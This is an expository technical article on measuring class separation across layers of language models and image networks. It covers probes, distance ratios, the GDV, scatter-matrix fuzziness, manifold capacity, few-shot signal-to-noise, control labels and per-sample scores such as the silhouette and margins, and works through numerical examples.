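# Class Separation Across Layers in Language Models and Vision Networks

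## Representations, layers, classes and units

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's representation at that layer. Because the list has a fixed length, it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If a thousand photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, pass through a network, every layer produces a thousand points. A class is any set of inputs that share a label chosen by the experimenter. Class separation is the degree to which points of the same class lie close together and apart from points of other classes.

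In image classifiers, class separation generally grows from layer to layer. In language models, it may rise with depth, fall, or peak somewhere in the middle, depending on the model's training and on how the experimenter defines classes and measures separation. Knowing which vector researchers take from each kind of network helps explain why the two are hard to compare.

### An image in a convolutional network

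*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of image classifiers that includes ResNet-50, still a common test case. Suppose its input is a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a goldfinch, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer slides 64 filters, each 7 pixels square, across the photograph in steps of two pixels, an operation called convolution. Each filter produces one number at each position, and together these numbers form a 112-by-112 map, called a channel, of how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Deeper layers apply the same operation to the maps from earlier layers, and the maps become smaller and more numerous through the network.

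| Point in ResNet-50 | Map size | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After averaging | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The second to fifth stages contain 16 blocks in total. Each block uses three convolutions to compute a correction F(x) to its input x, then outputs F(x) + x. After the last block, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a final linear layer turns the resulting 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores, one for each class.

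To get one vector per layer, a researcher could join all the numbers in a row of the table, but the result can be very long. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) note that the first few layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, hold a few million numbers per image, and that a linear classifier on top of them would take up gigabytes. For ResNet-50 they therefore pooled each channel, which shortens the vector to one number per channel. The pooled number reflects how much of a pattern the image contains, but not where the pattern is.

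*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapts the transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. This vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 pixels a side, the goldfinch image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, of 768 numbers in the "Base" version, and one extra vector, the classification token, joins the sequence. Twelve layers then update all 197 vectors, and the classifier takes the final state of the classification token as its input. Each vector keeps 768 numbers throughout, whereas the pooled vectors of ResNet-50 grow from 256 numbers to 2,048.

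### A sentence in a decoder language model

Most current chatbots use decoder language models, which predict each word from the words before it. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The doctor gave the patient a new drug." becomes nine tokens if each word and the full stop is one token. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers. It uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding.

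Every layer then changes the nine vectors in two steps. Attention adds to each vector a mixture of information from its own and earlier positions. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its result too. For one position, with x<sub>ℓ−1</sub> the vector before layer ℓ, a<sub>ℓ</sub> the output of attention and m<sub>ℓ</sub> that of the feed-forward network,

x<sub>ℓ</sub> = x<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + a<sub>ℓ</sub> + m<sub>ℓ</sub>.

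The vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at "patient" are for the token that comes next. The vector there contains no information about the later word "drug", because attention in a decoder covers only the current and earlier positions.

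"The representation at layer 8" usually means the residual stream at the end of the eighth block. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, for example, read every layer there, at the last token of the text. But researchers can also read vectors elsewhere in the block. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight places in each block by how well a linear classifier could use the vectors. In vision transformers, the inside of the feed-forward network was the best place for 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the end-of-block residual stream was best for 5.9%. In language models, the normalised vector just before the feed-forward network, at 60% of the depth, gave on average 86% of the improvement available from the best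 place over the final residual stream. A curve of separation against depth may therefore depend on where in the block the vectors are read.

A unit is one entry of a representation. In a convolutional network, the unit of interest is the channel. In a transformer, it could be a feed-forward neuron or a single coordinate of the residual stream. The feed-forward network expands the vector, typically to four times the width of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function to each number, then compresses the result back. The neurons are the intermediate numbers. It is doubtful whether a single residual stream coordinate is a meaningful unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change what each coordinate means but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The neurons can't be rotated in this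 way, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

The choice of coordinates matters more in trained models than the argument implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model reached extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. If they are right, the special coordinates are a side effect of training and have no necessary role in the computation.

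### One vector for a whole text

Sorting texts by topic requires one vector per text, but a layer of GPT-2 holds nine vectors for the sentence about the doctor, one per token. Token pooling reduces them to one. In a decoder, only the last position can draw on the entire text, so last-token pooling is the most common choice, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025).

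*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token vectors drops sharply as texts get longer. The influence of an early word has to pass through to that one final position. Averaging over all tokens avoids this bottleneck but dilutes anything that only a few words express. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens keeps such rare signals but is more exposed to outliers. No rule is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested texts on environmental, social and governance matters, and the last token did best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two. *PoolBench* (2026) defines many more variants, including averages over the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens and over content words alone.

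Studies pool token representations differently. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token, while Odonnat and colleagues average over all tokens except special markers. If two such studies disagree about where separation peaks in a model, pooling is one of the first things to check.

### What the networks learn to predict

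He and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Training adjusts the weights so that the right label gets a high score. Because the last step is linear, this puts direct pressure on the final layer's vectors to be separable by flat boundaries between the 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio stress that this pressure applies only to the final layer, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Researchers usually measure separation with the same labels used in training, so poor separation at the end of such a network would be surprising.

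Other image models learn without labels, which is called self-supervised training. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. BEiT and MAE hide some patches of an image and reconstruct them. DINOv2 learns from altered versions of images by matching the output of a teacher model, whose weights are a slowly changing average of its own. AIM predicts the next patch in a sequence, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word.

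Language models mostly learn from unlabelled text. GPT-2 and other decoders learn to predict the next word. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which is designed to use context on both sides of a word in every layer, learns chiefly to fill in masked words. Neither objective uses labels that mark a text as medical or a review as favourable.

A decoder language model has training classes, because predicting the next word is a classification task with the whole vocabulary as the list of classes. Each word is a label, as "goldfinch" is for an image classifier. These are seldom the labels an experimenter means when asking whether a model separates topics. Comparing a labelled image classifier with a language model tested on topics therefore changes both the kind of data and the relation between the training classes and the measured classes, and any difference in their curves could come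 from either.

### Three kinds of class in language

The sentence about the doctor can illustrate all the main choices. Consider the vector at "patient".

An input-word class consists of all occurrences of one word, such as "patient", in any sentence. One can also group occurrences by part-of-speech tag. The noun class then includes "doctor" as well as the noun "patient", but excludes "patient" in "Be patient with him", where it is an adjective. Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, built both kinds of class from an annotated corpus, using the 80 most frequent words and the 33 most frequent part-of-speech tags, and drew 50 occurrences for each. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

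A vector's predicted-word class is determined by the next token. The token after "patient" is "a", so the vector at "patient" is in the same class as the vector at "bought" in "She bought a car". He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, use this label at every position of a text. Models like BERT predict a hidden word instead, so if a mask replaces "patient", the vector at the mask is in the predicted-word class of "patient".

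Content classes group whole texts by topic, meaning, grammatical construction, sentiment or correct answer. "The surgeon closed the wound" can belong to the same topic class as a sentence that shares no word with it except "the". Saglam and colleagues examine whether a model's vectors for abstracts of scientific papers separate by field, using six fields that include physics and computer science.

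The same vector can be labeled by the word just read or by the next word. When separation is measured by plain distance, the vectors for "patient" cannot both form one tight cluster and be spread among separate tight clusters for the words that follow. A finding that separation falls with depth may therefore hold for the word just read while separation by the next word rises in the same layers.

### Probes, and three questions

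The simplest way to check whether a layer separates its classes is to fit a linear classifier to its vectors, a device known as a probe. Alain and Bengio define it as

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the representation, W holds one row of weights per class, b one offset per class, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Fitting changes only W and b. The network itself stays as it is, and the authors compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The result for a layer is the probe's accuracy, preferably on samples that it did not see during fitting. Any labels will do, including ones that played no part in the network's training.

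A probe does not measure how much information a layer contains. Whatever a deeper layer of an image classifier holds about the image, it computed from the layer before, so information about the class can only stay level or shrink on the way up. Yet probes generally do better in deeper layers. What improves is the form of the information, which becomes easier for a linear boundary to use. (For the vector at a single token the restriction does not hold in this way, since attention can bring in information from other positions.)

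A probe can be accurate simply because there are fewer samples than dimensions. A flat boundary can then divide almost any set of points, however they are labeled. Some of the models Saglam and colleagues studied have vectors of 4,096 numbers or more, so the team dropped two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts. High accuracy also does not prove that training produced the separation. Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers in a small network for handwritten digits already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

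A probe's accuracy is also a single number for a whole layer, which leaves several questions open. One is how separation changes from the first layer to the last, and whether images and text differ in this respect for any reason other than the training objective. Another is how to score a single sample, since a good average may hide a minority of samples that lie among the wrong class. A third is what good class separation in a layer implies about any one unit, since rotating the residual stream changes the coordinates but preserves every distance between points.

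## Measures of separation for whole classes

Once a probe reaches 100% accuracy, its accuracy can't show any further increase in separation. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) fitted probes to distinguish ordinary text from arithmetic in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Accuracy was perfect in every layer after the embedding, so a flat boundary separates the two sets of vectors in each of those layers. Because accuracy does not measure how far apart the sets are, the researchers added a measure based on distance.

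Aggregate measures summarise a whole layer in one number. Silhouette and nearest-neighbour scores use similar distances but apply to one sample at a time. Aggregate measures differ in the kinds of geometry they give higher values to, and two of them can rank the same pair of layers in opposite orders.

### Distance ratios and the GDV

The simplest distance measure divides the average distance between samples of different classes by the average distance between samples of the same class:

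R = d<sub>between</sub> / d<sub>within</sub>.

If the labels are unrelated to position, R is close to 1. R has no upper limit, because the denominator shrinks towards zero as each class contracts to a point. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves R unchanged.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, take a difference instead of a ratio. Their generalized discrimination value (GDV) first standardises each coordinate: subtract its mean over all samples, divide by its standard deviation, then halve the result. For K classes in D dimensions,

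GDV = (1/√D) · [ (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> d(C<sub>k</sub>) − (2/(K(K−1))) Σ<sub>k<m</sub> d(C<sub>k</sub>, C<sub>m</sub>) ].

Here d(C<sub>k</sub>) is the mean distance between two samples of class k, and d(C<sub>k</sub>, C<sub>m</sub>) is the mean distance from a sample of class k to one of class m. The GDV is about zero for shuffled labels and becomes more negative as separation improves.

The minus sign before the between-class term is easy to get wrong because some later papers print it differently. *Hidden Classification Layers* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2023) has a plus sign there. This must be a misprint, because the paper gives a value of −1 for perfectly separable classes, and a sum of distances cannot be negative.

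Schilling and colleagues tested the GDV on two artificial Gaussian clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The GDV was −0.72 when the clusters were tight, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, and −0.14 when the standard deviation was 1 and they overlapped heavily. They also trained 15-layer networks on three image datasets and found that a lower GDV in the final layer was associated with higher test accuracy.

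They describe −1 as perfect separation, but the formula gives that value only for two classes of equal size. Standardising fixes the total spread of the data, which limits how far apart the classes can be on average. With K equal classes, each shrunk to a single point, the lowest possible GDV is −√(K/(2(K−1))). That is −0.87 for three classes, about −0.75 for ten and −0.71 for a thousand. Two classes of unequal size can go below −1. A GDV of −0.7 may therefore mean moderate separation between two classes or nearly complete collapse among a thousand.

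### Scatter matrices and separation fuzziness

An average distance ignores direction. Scatter matrices keep it. With μ<sub>k</sub> the mean of class k, n<sub>k</sub> its number of samples, μ the mean of all n samples and ᵀ the transpose,

S<sub>W</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>ki</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>)(x<sub>ki</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>)ᵀ

S<sub>B</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>k</sub> (μ<sub>k</sub> − μ)(μ<sub>k</sub> − μ)ᵀ.

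The within-class matrix S<sub>W</sub> describes how samples vary around their own class mean, and the between-class matrix S<sub>B</sub> how the class means vary around the overall mean. He and Su's separation fuzziness combines them as

fuzziness = tr(S<sub>W</sub> S<sub>B</sub><sup>+</sup>),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S<sub>B</sub><sup>+</sup> is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts S<sub>B</sub> only along directions in which the class means differ. Fuzziness runs from zero, when every class has shrunk to its mean, upwards without limit. Lower is better.

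For two classes of equal size, the formula reduces to four times the within-class variance along the line through the two class means, divided by the squared distance between the means. The tight Gaussian clusters score 0.08 and the broad ones score 2.

*Deep Image Segmentation via Discriminant Feature Learning* (2026) inverts S<sub>W</sub> instead and multiplies S<sub>W</sub><sup>−1</sup> by S<sub>B</sub>, so larger values mean better separation. The two versions are not interchangeable, because inverting S<sub>W</sub> takes account of within-class variation in every direction, whereas fuzziness considers only directions that connect class means.

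Either measure can change for two reasons, as *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) points out for the closely related Fisher ratio. A layer can move the class means apart without increasing the variation within each class, or it can pull each class closer around a fixed mean. Tracking the two matrices separately would show which of these a layer does.

### Two parallel lines

Measures of separation can disagree when classes are long and narrow. For example, one class might consist of the eleven points (0, 0), (1, 1), up to (10, 10), and the other of the same points moved up by one: (0, 1), (1, 2), up to (10, 11). The boundary y = x + ½ divides these two parallel diagonal lines of points without error, but most points are much closer to some members of the other class than to the far end of their own.

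The table compares this case with the Gaussian clusters. Schilling and colleagues report the two GDVs for the clusters, and the other numbers follow from the formulas.

| | Tight clusters | Broad clusters | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio (higher is better) | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| GDV (lower is better) | −0.72 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Fuzziness (lower is better) | 0.08 | 2 | 40 |
| Best linear classifier | over 99.9% | 76% | 100% |

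Measured by distance, the parallel lines are less well separated than the broad clusters, and even less than classes with random labels. Yet a linear classifier labels every sample on the lines correctly and misclassifies about a quarter of those in the broad clusters. Standardising the coordinates doesn't fix this problem with the GDV, because the lines run diagonally and both coordinates already have almost the same spread. It would help considerably if the lines ran along an axis.

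Fuzziness fails too, because the line between the class means is vertical and each class varies a lot in that direction. The version that inverts S<sub>W</sub> does better. If the points also scatter across their lines with a standard deviation of 0.1, its value is 12.5 for both the parallel lines and the tight clusters, and only 0.5 for the broad clusters.

Both verdicts are correct because separation depends on what a later layer computes. The parallel lines are badly separated if that layer sorts samples by their distance from a class average, but perfectly separated if it applies a weighted sum and a threshold.

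### Manifold capacity

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, start from the flat boundary. They call the set of representations of one class that class's manifold. For a layer with N dimensions and P classes, they assign each whole class at random to one of two sides, so that cats and teapots might be on one side and dogs and lorries on the other. They then ask whether some hyperplane puts every sample of every class on its assigned side.

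With few classes this nearly always works, and with many it nearly always fails. When P and N are large, the change from one to the other is abrupt. The ratio P/N at which it happens is the manifold capacity, α. For classes of M samples each,

2/M ≤ α ≤ 2.

The upper limit applies when each class is a single point, and the lower limit when the classes have no structure, so that the hyperplane must in effect separate M · P unrelated points. In a 768-dimensional layer with 50 samples per class, up to about 31 structureless classes would remain separable, compared with up to 1,536 classes that had each collapsed to a point.

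Capacity can be measured by trial and error. For *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues varied the number of dimensions until a linear classifier could separate about half of 51 random assignments. There is also a theoretical estimate, which Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, set out for language models. Draw a random direction g. Find the closest vector v\* that has all samples of the class on one side of the hyperplane it defines. The average squared correction gives the capacity:

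1/α = average over g of ‖v\*(g) − g‖².

If a class is a single point, half of all random directions need no correction, the average squared correction is ½, and the capacity is 2, the known value for points. A broad class needs larger corrections. The estimate assumes many classes and many dimensions, and *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* cautions that it may deviate from the true capacity when these numbers are small. Mamou and colleagues found that the estimate closely matched the capacity measured by trial in BERT.

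The theory also explains why a capacity is high or low. For each random direction, one point in the class, or in the region its samples enclose, determines the correction. Cohen and colleagues call it the anchor point. Three quantities then matter:

- the radius, which is how far the anchor points spread from the class centre;
- the dimension, which is the number of directions over which they spread;
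- the centre correlation, which is the average absolute correlation between pairs of class centres.

Capacity rises when the classes' radius, dimension or centre correlation falls. In the extreme case where each class fills an unbounded, randomly oriented subspace of dimension D, the capacity α is 1/(D + ½), or about 0.05 for 20 dimensions. Radii from different papers may not be comparable, because Cohen and colleagues divide the radius by the average distance between class centres, while Mamou and colleagues divide it by the length of the class centre's vector.

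Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech and measured capacity and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at five points in training. Capacity rose from 0.09 to 0.24 while F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.87, and the two had a correlation of 0.93. This is encouraging but weak evidence that capacity tracks how well a model can do a task, because two measures that both rise across five points will nearly always correlate strongly.

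### Learning a class from a few examples

Capacity concerns boundaries that fit all the available samples. A layer can also be judged by how well it separates new classes given only a few examples of each. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* illustrates this with coatis and numbats, two animals the network was not trained on. The simplest method averages the vectors of m example coatis and m example numbats, then assigns each new picture to the nearer average. This works very well on vectors from a trained image network and poorly on those from a network with random weights.

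In 2022 Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky derived a signal-to-noise ratio that predicts the error of this method from geometry. For samples of class A against class B, in the form that Xiong and colleagues use,

SNR(m) = ½ · (Δ² + b/m) / √( 1/(Dm) + V/m + Δ²(O<sub>A</sub> + O<sub>B</sub>/m) ).

Δ is the distance between the class centres divided by the typical spread of class A. The term b corrects for unequal spread and is zero when both classes have the same spread. D is the effective number of directions in which the classes vary, V is the overlap between the two classes' directions of variation, and O<sub>A</sub> and O<sub>B</sub> are the shares of each class's variance that lie along the line joining the centres. At a ratio of 0, classification is no better than guessing. If the differences in distance follow a bell curve, the error rate is about 16% at a ratio of 1 and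 about 2% at a ratio of 2.

More dimensions raise this ratio but reduce capacity. For two classes with Δ = 1, equal spread, negligible overlap and one example each, the ratio is 1 with four dimensions of variation and 2 with sixteen. When an example can deviate from its class centre in many directions, little of its deviation falls along the line used to tell the classes apart. Capacity falls because it requires every sample to be on the correct side of the boundary, and each additional direction gives a class another way to cross it.

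The two theories also use the word "dimension" for different quantities. One counts the directions in which anchor points spread, and the other counts the directions in which ordinary samples vary. Readers therefore need to know which was computed before judging a rise or fall in dimension as good or bad. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in few-shot accuracy across most layers of image networks came from an increase in the number of dimensions, while those in the human visual cortex came from the distance between class centres.

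Xiong and colleagues computed both sets of measures in one experiment. They gave eight language models a prompt of up to 500 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1, and recorded how accurately the model labelled the next sentence. Accuracy correlated with capacity at 0.83, with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.71, with radius at −0.78 and with anchor-point dimension at −0.87. For one model on five datasets, the correlations were 0.52, 0.34, −0.55 and −0.58 respectively. The signal-to-noise ratio had the weakest correlation both times, which is a little surprising because sorting by class averages described the models' answers better than the other learning rules the team tried. All of these correlations are probably larger than they would be among tasks of similar difficulty, because they pool very easy and very hard labellings.

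### Probe accuracy and control labels

Probe accuracy runs from chance to 100%, where chance is 50% for two equal classes and 0.1% for a thousand. Probes of the kind Alain and Bengio use leave the network fixed, so they avoid Schilling and colleagues' objection that inserting and training a new output layer changes the representations. A more serious problem is that the probe itself can learn, so its accuracy depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data as well as on the layer.

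The amount of training data can reverse the trend in a linear classifier's accuracy across layers. Mamou and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors for visible words. Accuracy rose from early to late layers when they trained on 80% of the samples, but fell when they trained on 10%. They attribute this to the tags separating within each word in later layers while the classes as a whole become more mixed. A classifier apparently needs many samples to use the separation within words.

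Control labels are a check on memorisation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, apply the method, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, to 25 language models. They give every distinct word form a random label, train an identical probe on those labels, and compute

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

Selectivity here describes a probe, not a unit. If a probe learns arbitrary labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is not evidence of meaningful structure.

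Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, reached accuracies of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English and selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for the lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share, started at accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, but their selectivity was near zero in every layer. Non-linear probes recovered the lexeme slightly more accurately than linear ones but were less selective, so part of their advantage probably came from memorisation.

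The early layers may contain information about the lexeme even when selectivity is near zero. Most lexemes have only a few forms, so a probe that can recognise each form can learn its lexeme and its random label equally well. The random-label control is more informative for inflection, where thousands of words share a label and are harder to memorise individually.

### What distorts a comparison between layers

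Activations can be far larger in one layer or model than in another. Li and Subramani found values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A raw difference between distances would mostly reflect this difference in scale. Ratios, fuzziness and the GDV are unaffected by a uniform change of scale, but a ratio of raw distances can still depend almost entirely on a few coordinates with extreme values. Scale also affects some probes. Li and Subramani's linear probe penalizes large weights, and a penalty of fixed strength has less effect where activations are large, because small weights are enough there.

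Standardising each coordinate removes that problem but creates another, because a coordinate that hardly varies then counts as much as any other. Schilling and colleagues report that the GDV does not depend on the number of dimensions, and demonstrate it by copying one coordinate of their clusters into a third dimension. The copy carries the same class information as the original. Adding 98 coordinates of pure noise to the tight clusters instead weakens their GDV from −0.72 to about −0.01, although the original two coordinates still separate them almost perfectly. A weak GDV in a layer of several thousand coordinates could therefore mean that the classes overlap, or that only a few coordinates distinguish them.

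The GDV can also change while linear separability stays the same. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets, whose average GDV was −0.115. The maps changed individual values by up to about 0.1 in either direction. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, and an invertible map preserves every linear boundary. Small changes in GDV between layers may therefore reflect only a different arrangement of equally separable classes.

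When dimensions outnumber samples, S<sub>W</sub> has no inverse, and a probe's perfect fit to its training samples is not evidence of separation. Kisako and colleagues used 800 of their 1,000 texts for fitting, and their vectors had several thousand entries. Their 100% accuracy is evidence of separation because it was measured on held-out texts. Capacity is measured without held-out samples, so the usual control is to shuffle samples among the classes and measure it again. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity after shuffling stayed constant across layers, so any rise above it reflects real class structure.

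Sample size affects capacity even when all layers have the same dimensions. Cohen and colleagues compared full classes of roughly 1,000 images each with classes limited to the highest-scoring 10% of those images. The smaller classes had higher capacity, partly because they contained fewer points, but the full classes improved more relative to shuffled classes. Capacity is therefore best reported as a multiple of its value for shuffled classes, and comparisons between layers should use the same samples and classes.

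| Measure | Range and direction | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 0 upwards; about 1 for random labels; higher is better | Compact classes that lie far apart | Narrow gaps between long classes; anything masked by a few extreme coordinates |
| GDV | About 0 for random labels; −1 at best for two equal classes, about −0.75 for ten | Compact classes, with all coordinates weighted equally | Long diagonal classes; class information confined to a few of many coordinates |
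| Separation fuzziness | 0 upwards; lower is better | Class means far apart relative to the scatter between them | Boundaries at an angle to the line between means; classes that share a mean |
| Manifold capacity | 2/M to 2; higher is better | Flat boundaries for arbitrary groupings of classes | The width of the gap; curved boundaries |
| Few-shot signal-to-noise ratio | About 0 for guessing; higher is better | Classes that a few examples can represent | Boundaries that take many examples to find |
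| Probe accuracy | Chance to 100%; higher is better | Any flat boundary that also works on new samples | The width of the gap; memorisation, unless control labels expose it |

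## Measures of separation for single samples

A layer can have the same average separation whether all samples are moderately well separated from other classes, or most are very well separated and a few lie deep in another class. Scores for individual samples distinguish these cases. The four kinds of score in common use compare a sample with the other samples on average, with its nearest neighbours, with the class means, or with a fitted boundary.

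### Four scores

The statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette in 1987 as a way to judge clusters. For one sample, let a be its mean distance to the other samples of its own class. Then compute its mean distance to the samples of each other class, and let b be the smallest of these. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette runs from −1 to 1. At 0.5, the sample's own class is on average half as far away as the nearest other class. A negative value means another class is closer on average. Like the GDV, it favours compact classes.

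Neighbour agreement is the share of a sample's k nearest neighbours that have its label. It depends only on the order of the distances, so a class can be long, curved or in several pieces and still score 100%. The score has to be compared with the chance level, which is higher when classes overlap. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, with 100 high, 100 middling and 100 low images for each property. The chance level would have been 11.1% if the nine groups were separate, but some images belonged to several groups, which raised it to 15.2%. In the early layers of all four vision models they compared, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it.

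The class-mean margin is the distance from a sample to the nearest mean of another class, minus the distance to its own class's mean. It is positive when labelling the sample by its nearest class mean would be correct. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, use a variant for TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled example rows in its input. They take the cosine similarity between a row's vector and each class mean, and subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. This difference is never negative, so a row whose vector is much more similar to the wrong class's mean than to any other also gets a high score. To catch such rows, they also record the correct class's rank by similarity.

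The boundary margin is the signed distance from a sample to a fitted hyperplane. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset c, it is

y(w · x + c) / ‖w‖,

where y is +1 for samples of the class and −1 for all others. A positive value means that the sample is on its correct side. Mamou and colleagues use such distances in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* under the name "SVM fields". An SVM, or support vector machine, is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples, and their version tolerates some samples on the wrong side. They fit one boundary for each class against all the others, keep only the distances of that class's own samples, divide them by the distance between the mean of the class and the mean of the rest, and pool the results over all classes.

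The share of fields above zero is therefore the share of each class's samples that its classifier accepts. Samples that a classifier wrongly accepts are not counted, so a classifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. When Mamou and colleagues grouped BERT's vectors at masked words by part of speech, the peak of the distribution moved to higher values in deeper layers when the fields were divided, and to lower values when they were not. Accuracy was the same either way, because dividing a field by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

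### Six points on a line

Suppose a layer has a single unit. Its values are 0, 1 and 6 for the samples in class A, and 7, 8 and 9 for those in class B. The table gives all four scores, with k = 2 for neighbour agreement and a boundary at 6.5.

| Sample | Silhouette | Neighbour agreement | Class-mean margin | Boundary margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 0.56 | 100% | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| A at 1 | 0.57 | 100% | 5.7 | 5.5 |
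| A at 6 | −0.64 | 0% | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| B at 7 | 0.68 | 50% | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| B at 8 | 0.82 | 100% | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| B at 9 | 0.78 | 100% | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 75% | 4.1 | 2.8 |

The point at 6 belongs to A. Its distances to the other A points are 6 and 5, so a = 5.5. Its distances to the B points are 1, 2 and 3, so b = 2. Its silhouette is (2 − 5.5)/5.5, or about −0.64. Its nearest neighbour, at 7, and its next nearest are both in B. The mean of A is 2.33 and the mean of B is 8, so the point is 3.67 from its own class mean and 2 from the other.

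A threshold at 6.5 nevertheless divides the classes perfectly. A support vector machine would choose this threshold because it is halfway between the closest points of opposite classes. Five samples have an average silhouette of 0.68, while one is closer on average to the other class than to its own, so the overall mean of 0.46 gives the false impression of moderate separation throughout the layer.

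The position of the perfect boundary depends on the sample in question. If the point at 6 is left out of the fitting, the boundary moves to 4, halfway between 1 and 7, and the point ends up two units on the wrong side. Leaving out the point at 7 instead moves the boundary to 7, onto that point. The other four samples keep their scores when left out. The classifier therefore gets all six samples right when fitted on all of them, but only four clearly right when each is left out in turn. The class-mean margin has a milder version of the same problem, because each sample pulls its class's mean towards itself. Without the point at 6, the mean of A is 0.5 and the point's margin falls from −1.7 to −3.5.

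### What the spread of scores reveals

A few samples can largely determine an average. If the A point at 0 moves to −60, the mean boundary margin rises from 2.8 to 12.8, although nothing near the boundary has changed. But the mean silhouette falls from 0.46 to 0.20, because the two remaining A points are now far from a member of their own class. The median boundary margin stays at 2 and would have been a safer summary.

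Subclasses produce a different pattern of scores. Suppose class A consists of two clusters, at 0 and 1 and at 20 and 21, with class B between them at 10 and 11. Every sample's nearest neighbour shares its label, but all four A points have silhouettes between −0.25 and −0.29, and every class-mean margin is zero because both class means are 10.5. When neighbour agreement is high and silhouettes are negative, the class probably has several parts.

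Parts of speech have this structure in language models, because each word forms its own cluster. Mamou and colleagues identified 25 words that occur with at least three different tags, such as "cut" and "back". In BERT's first layer, occurrences of the same word lie close together whatever their tag. A noun occurrence of "cut" will therefore tend to have verbs among its neighbours. This problem does not arise for "the", which is always a determiner. An average over all words combines both cases, so it depends heavily on how many ambiguous words the sample contains.

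Mislabelled samples usually score badly on all four measures, and most of their neighbours belong to one other class. But a correctly labelled sample of a rare kind can show the same pattern. Tracking how a sample's neighbours change from layer to layer helps somewhat in distinguishing the two.

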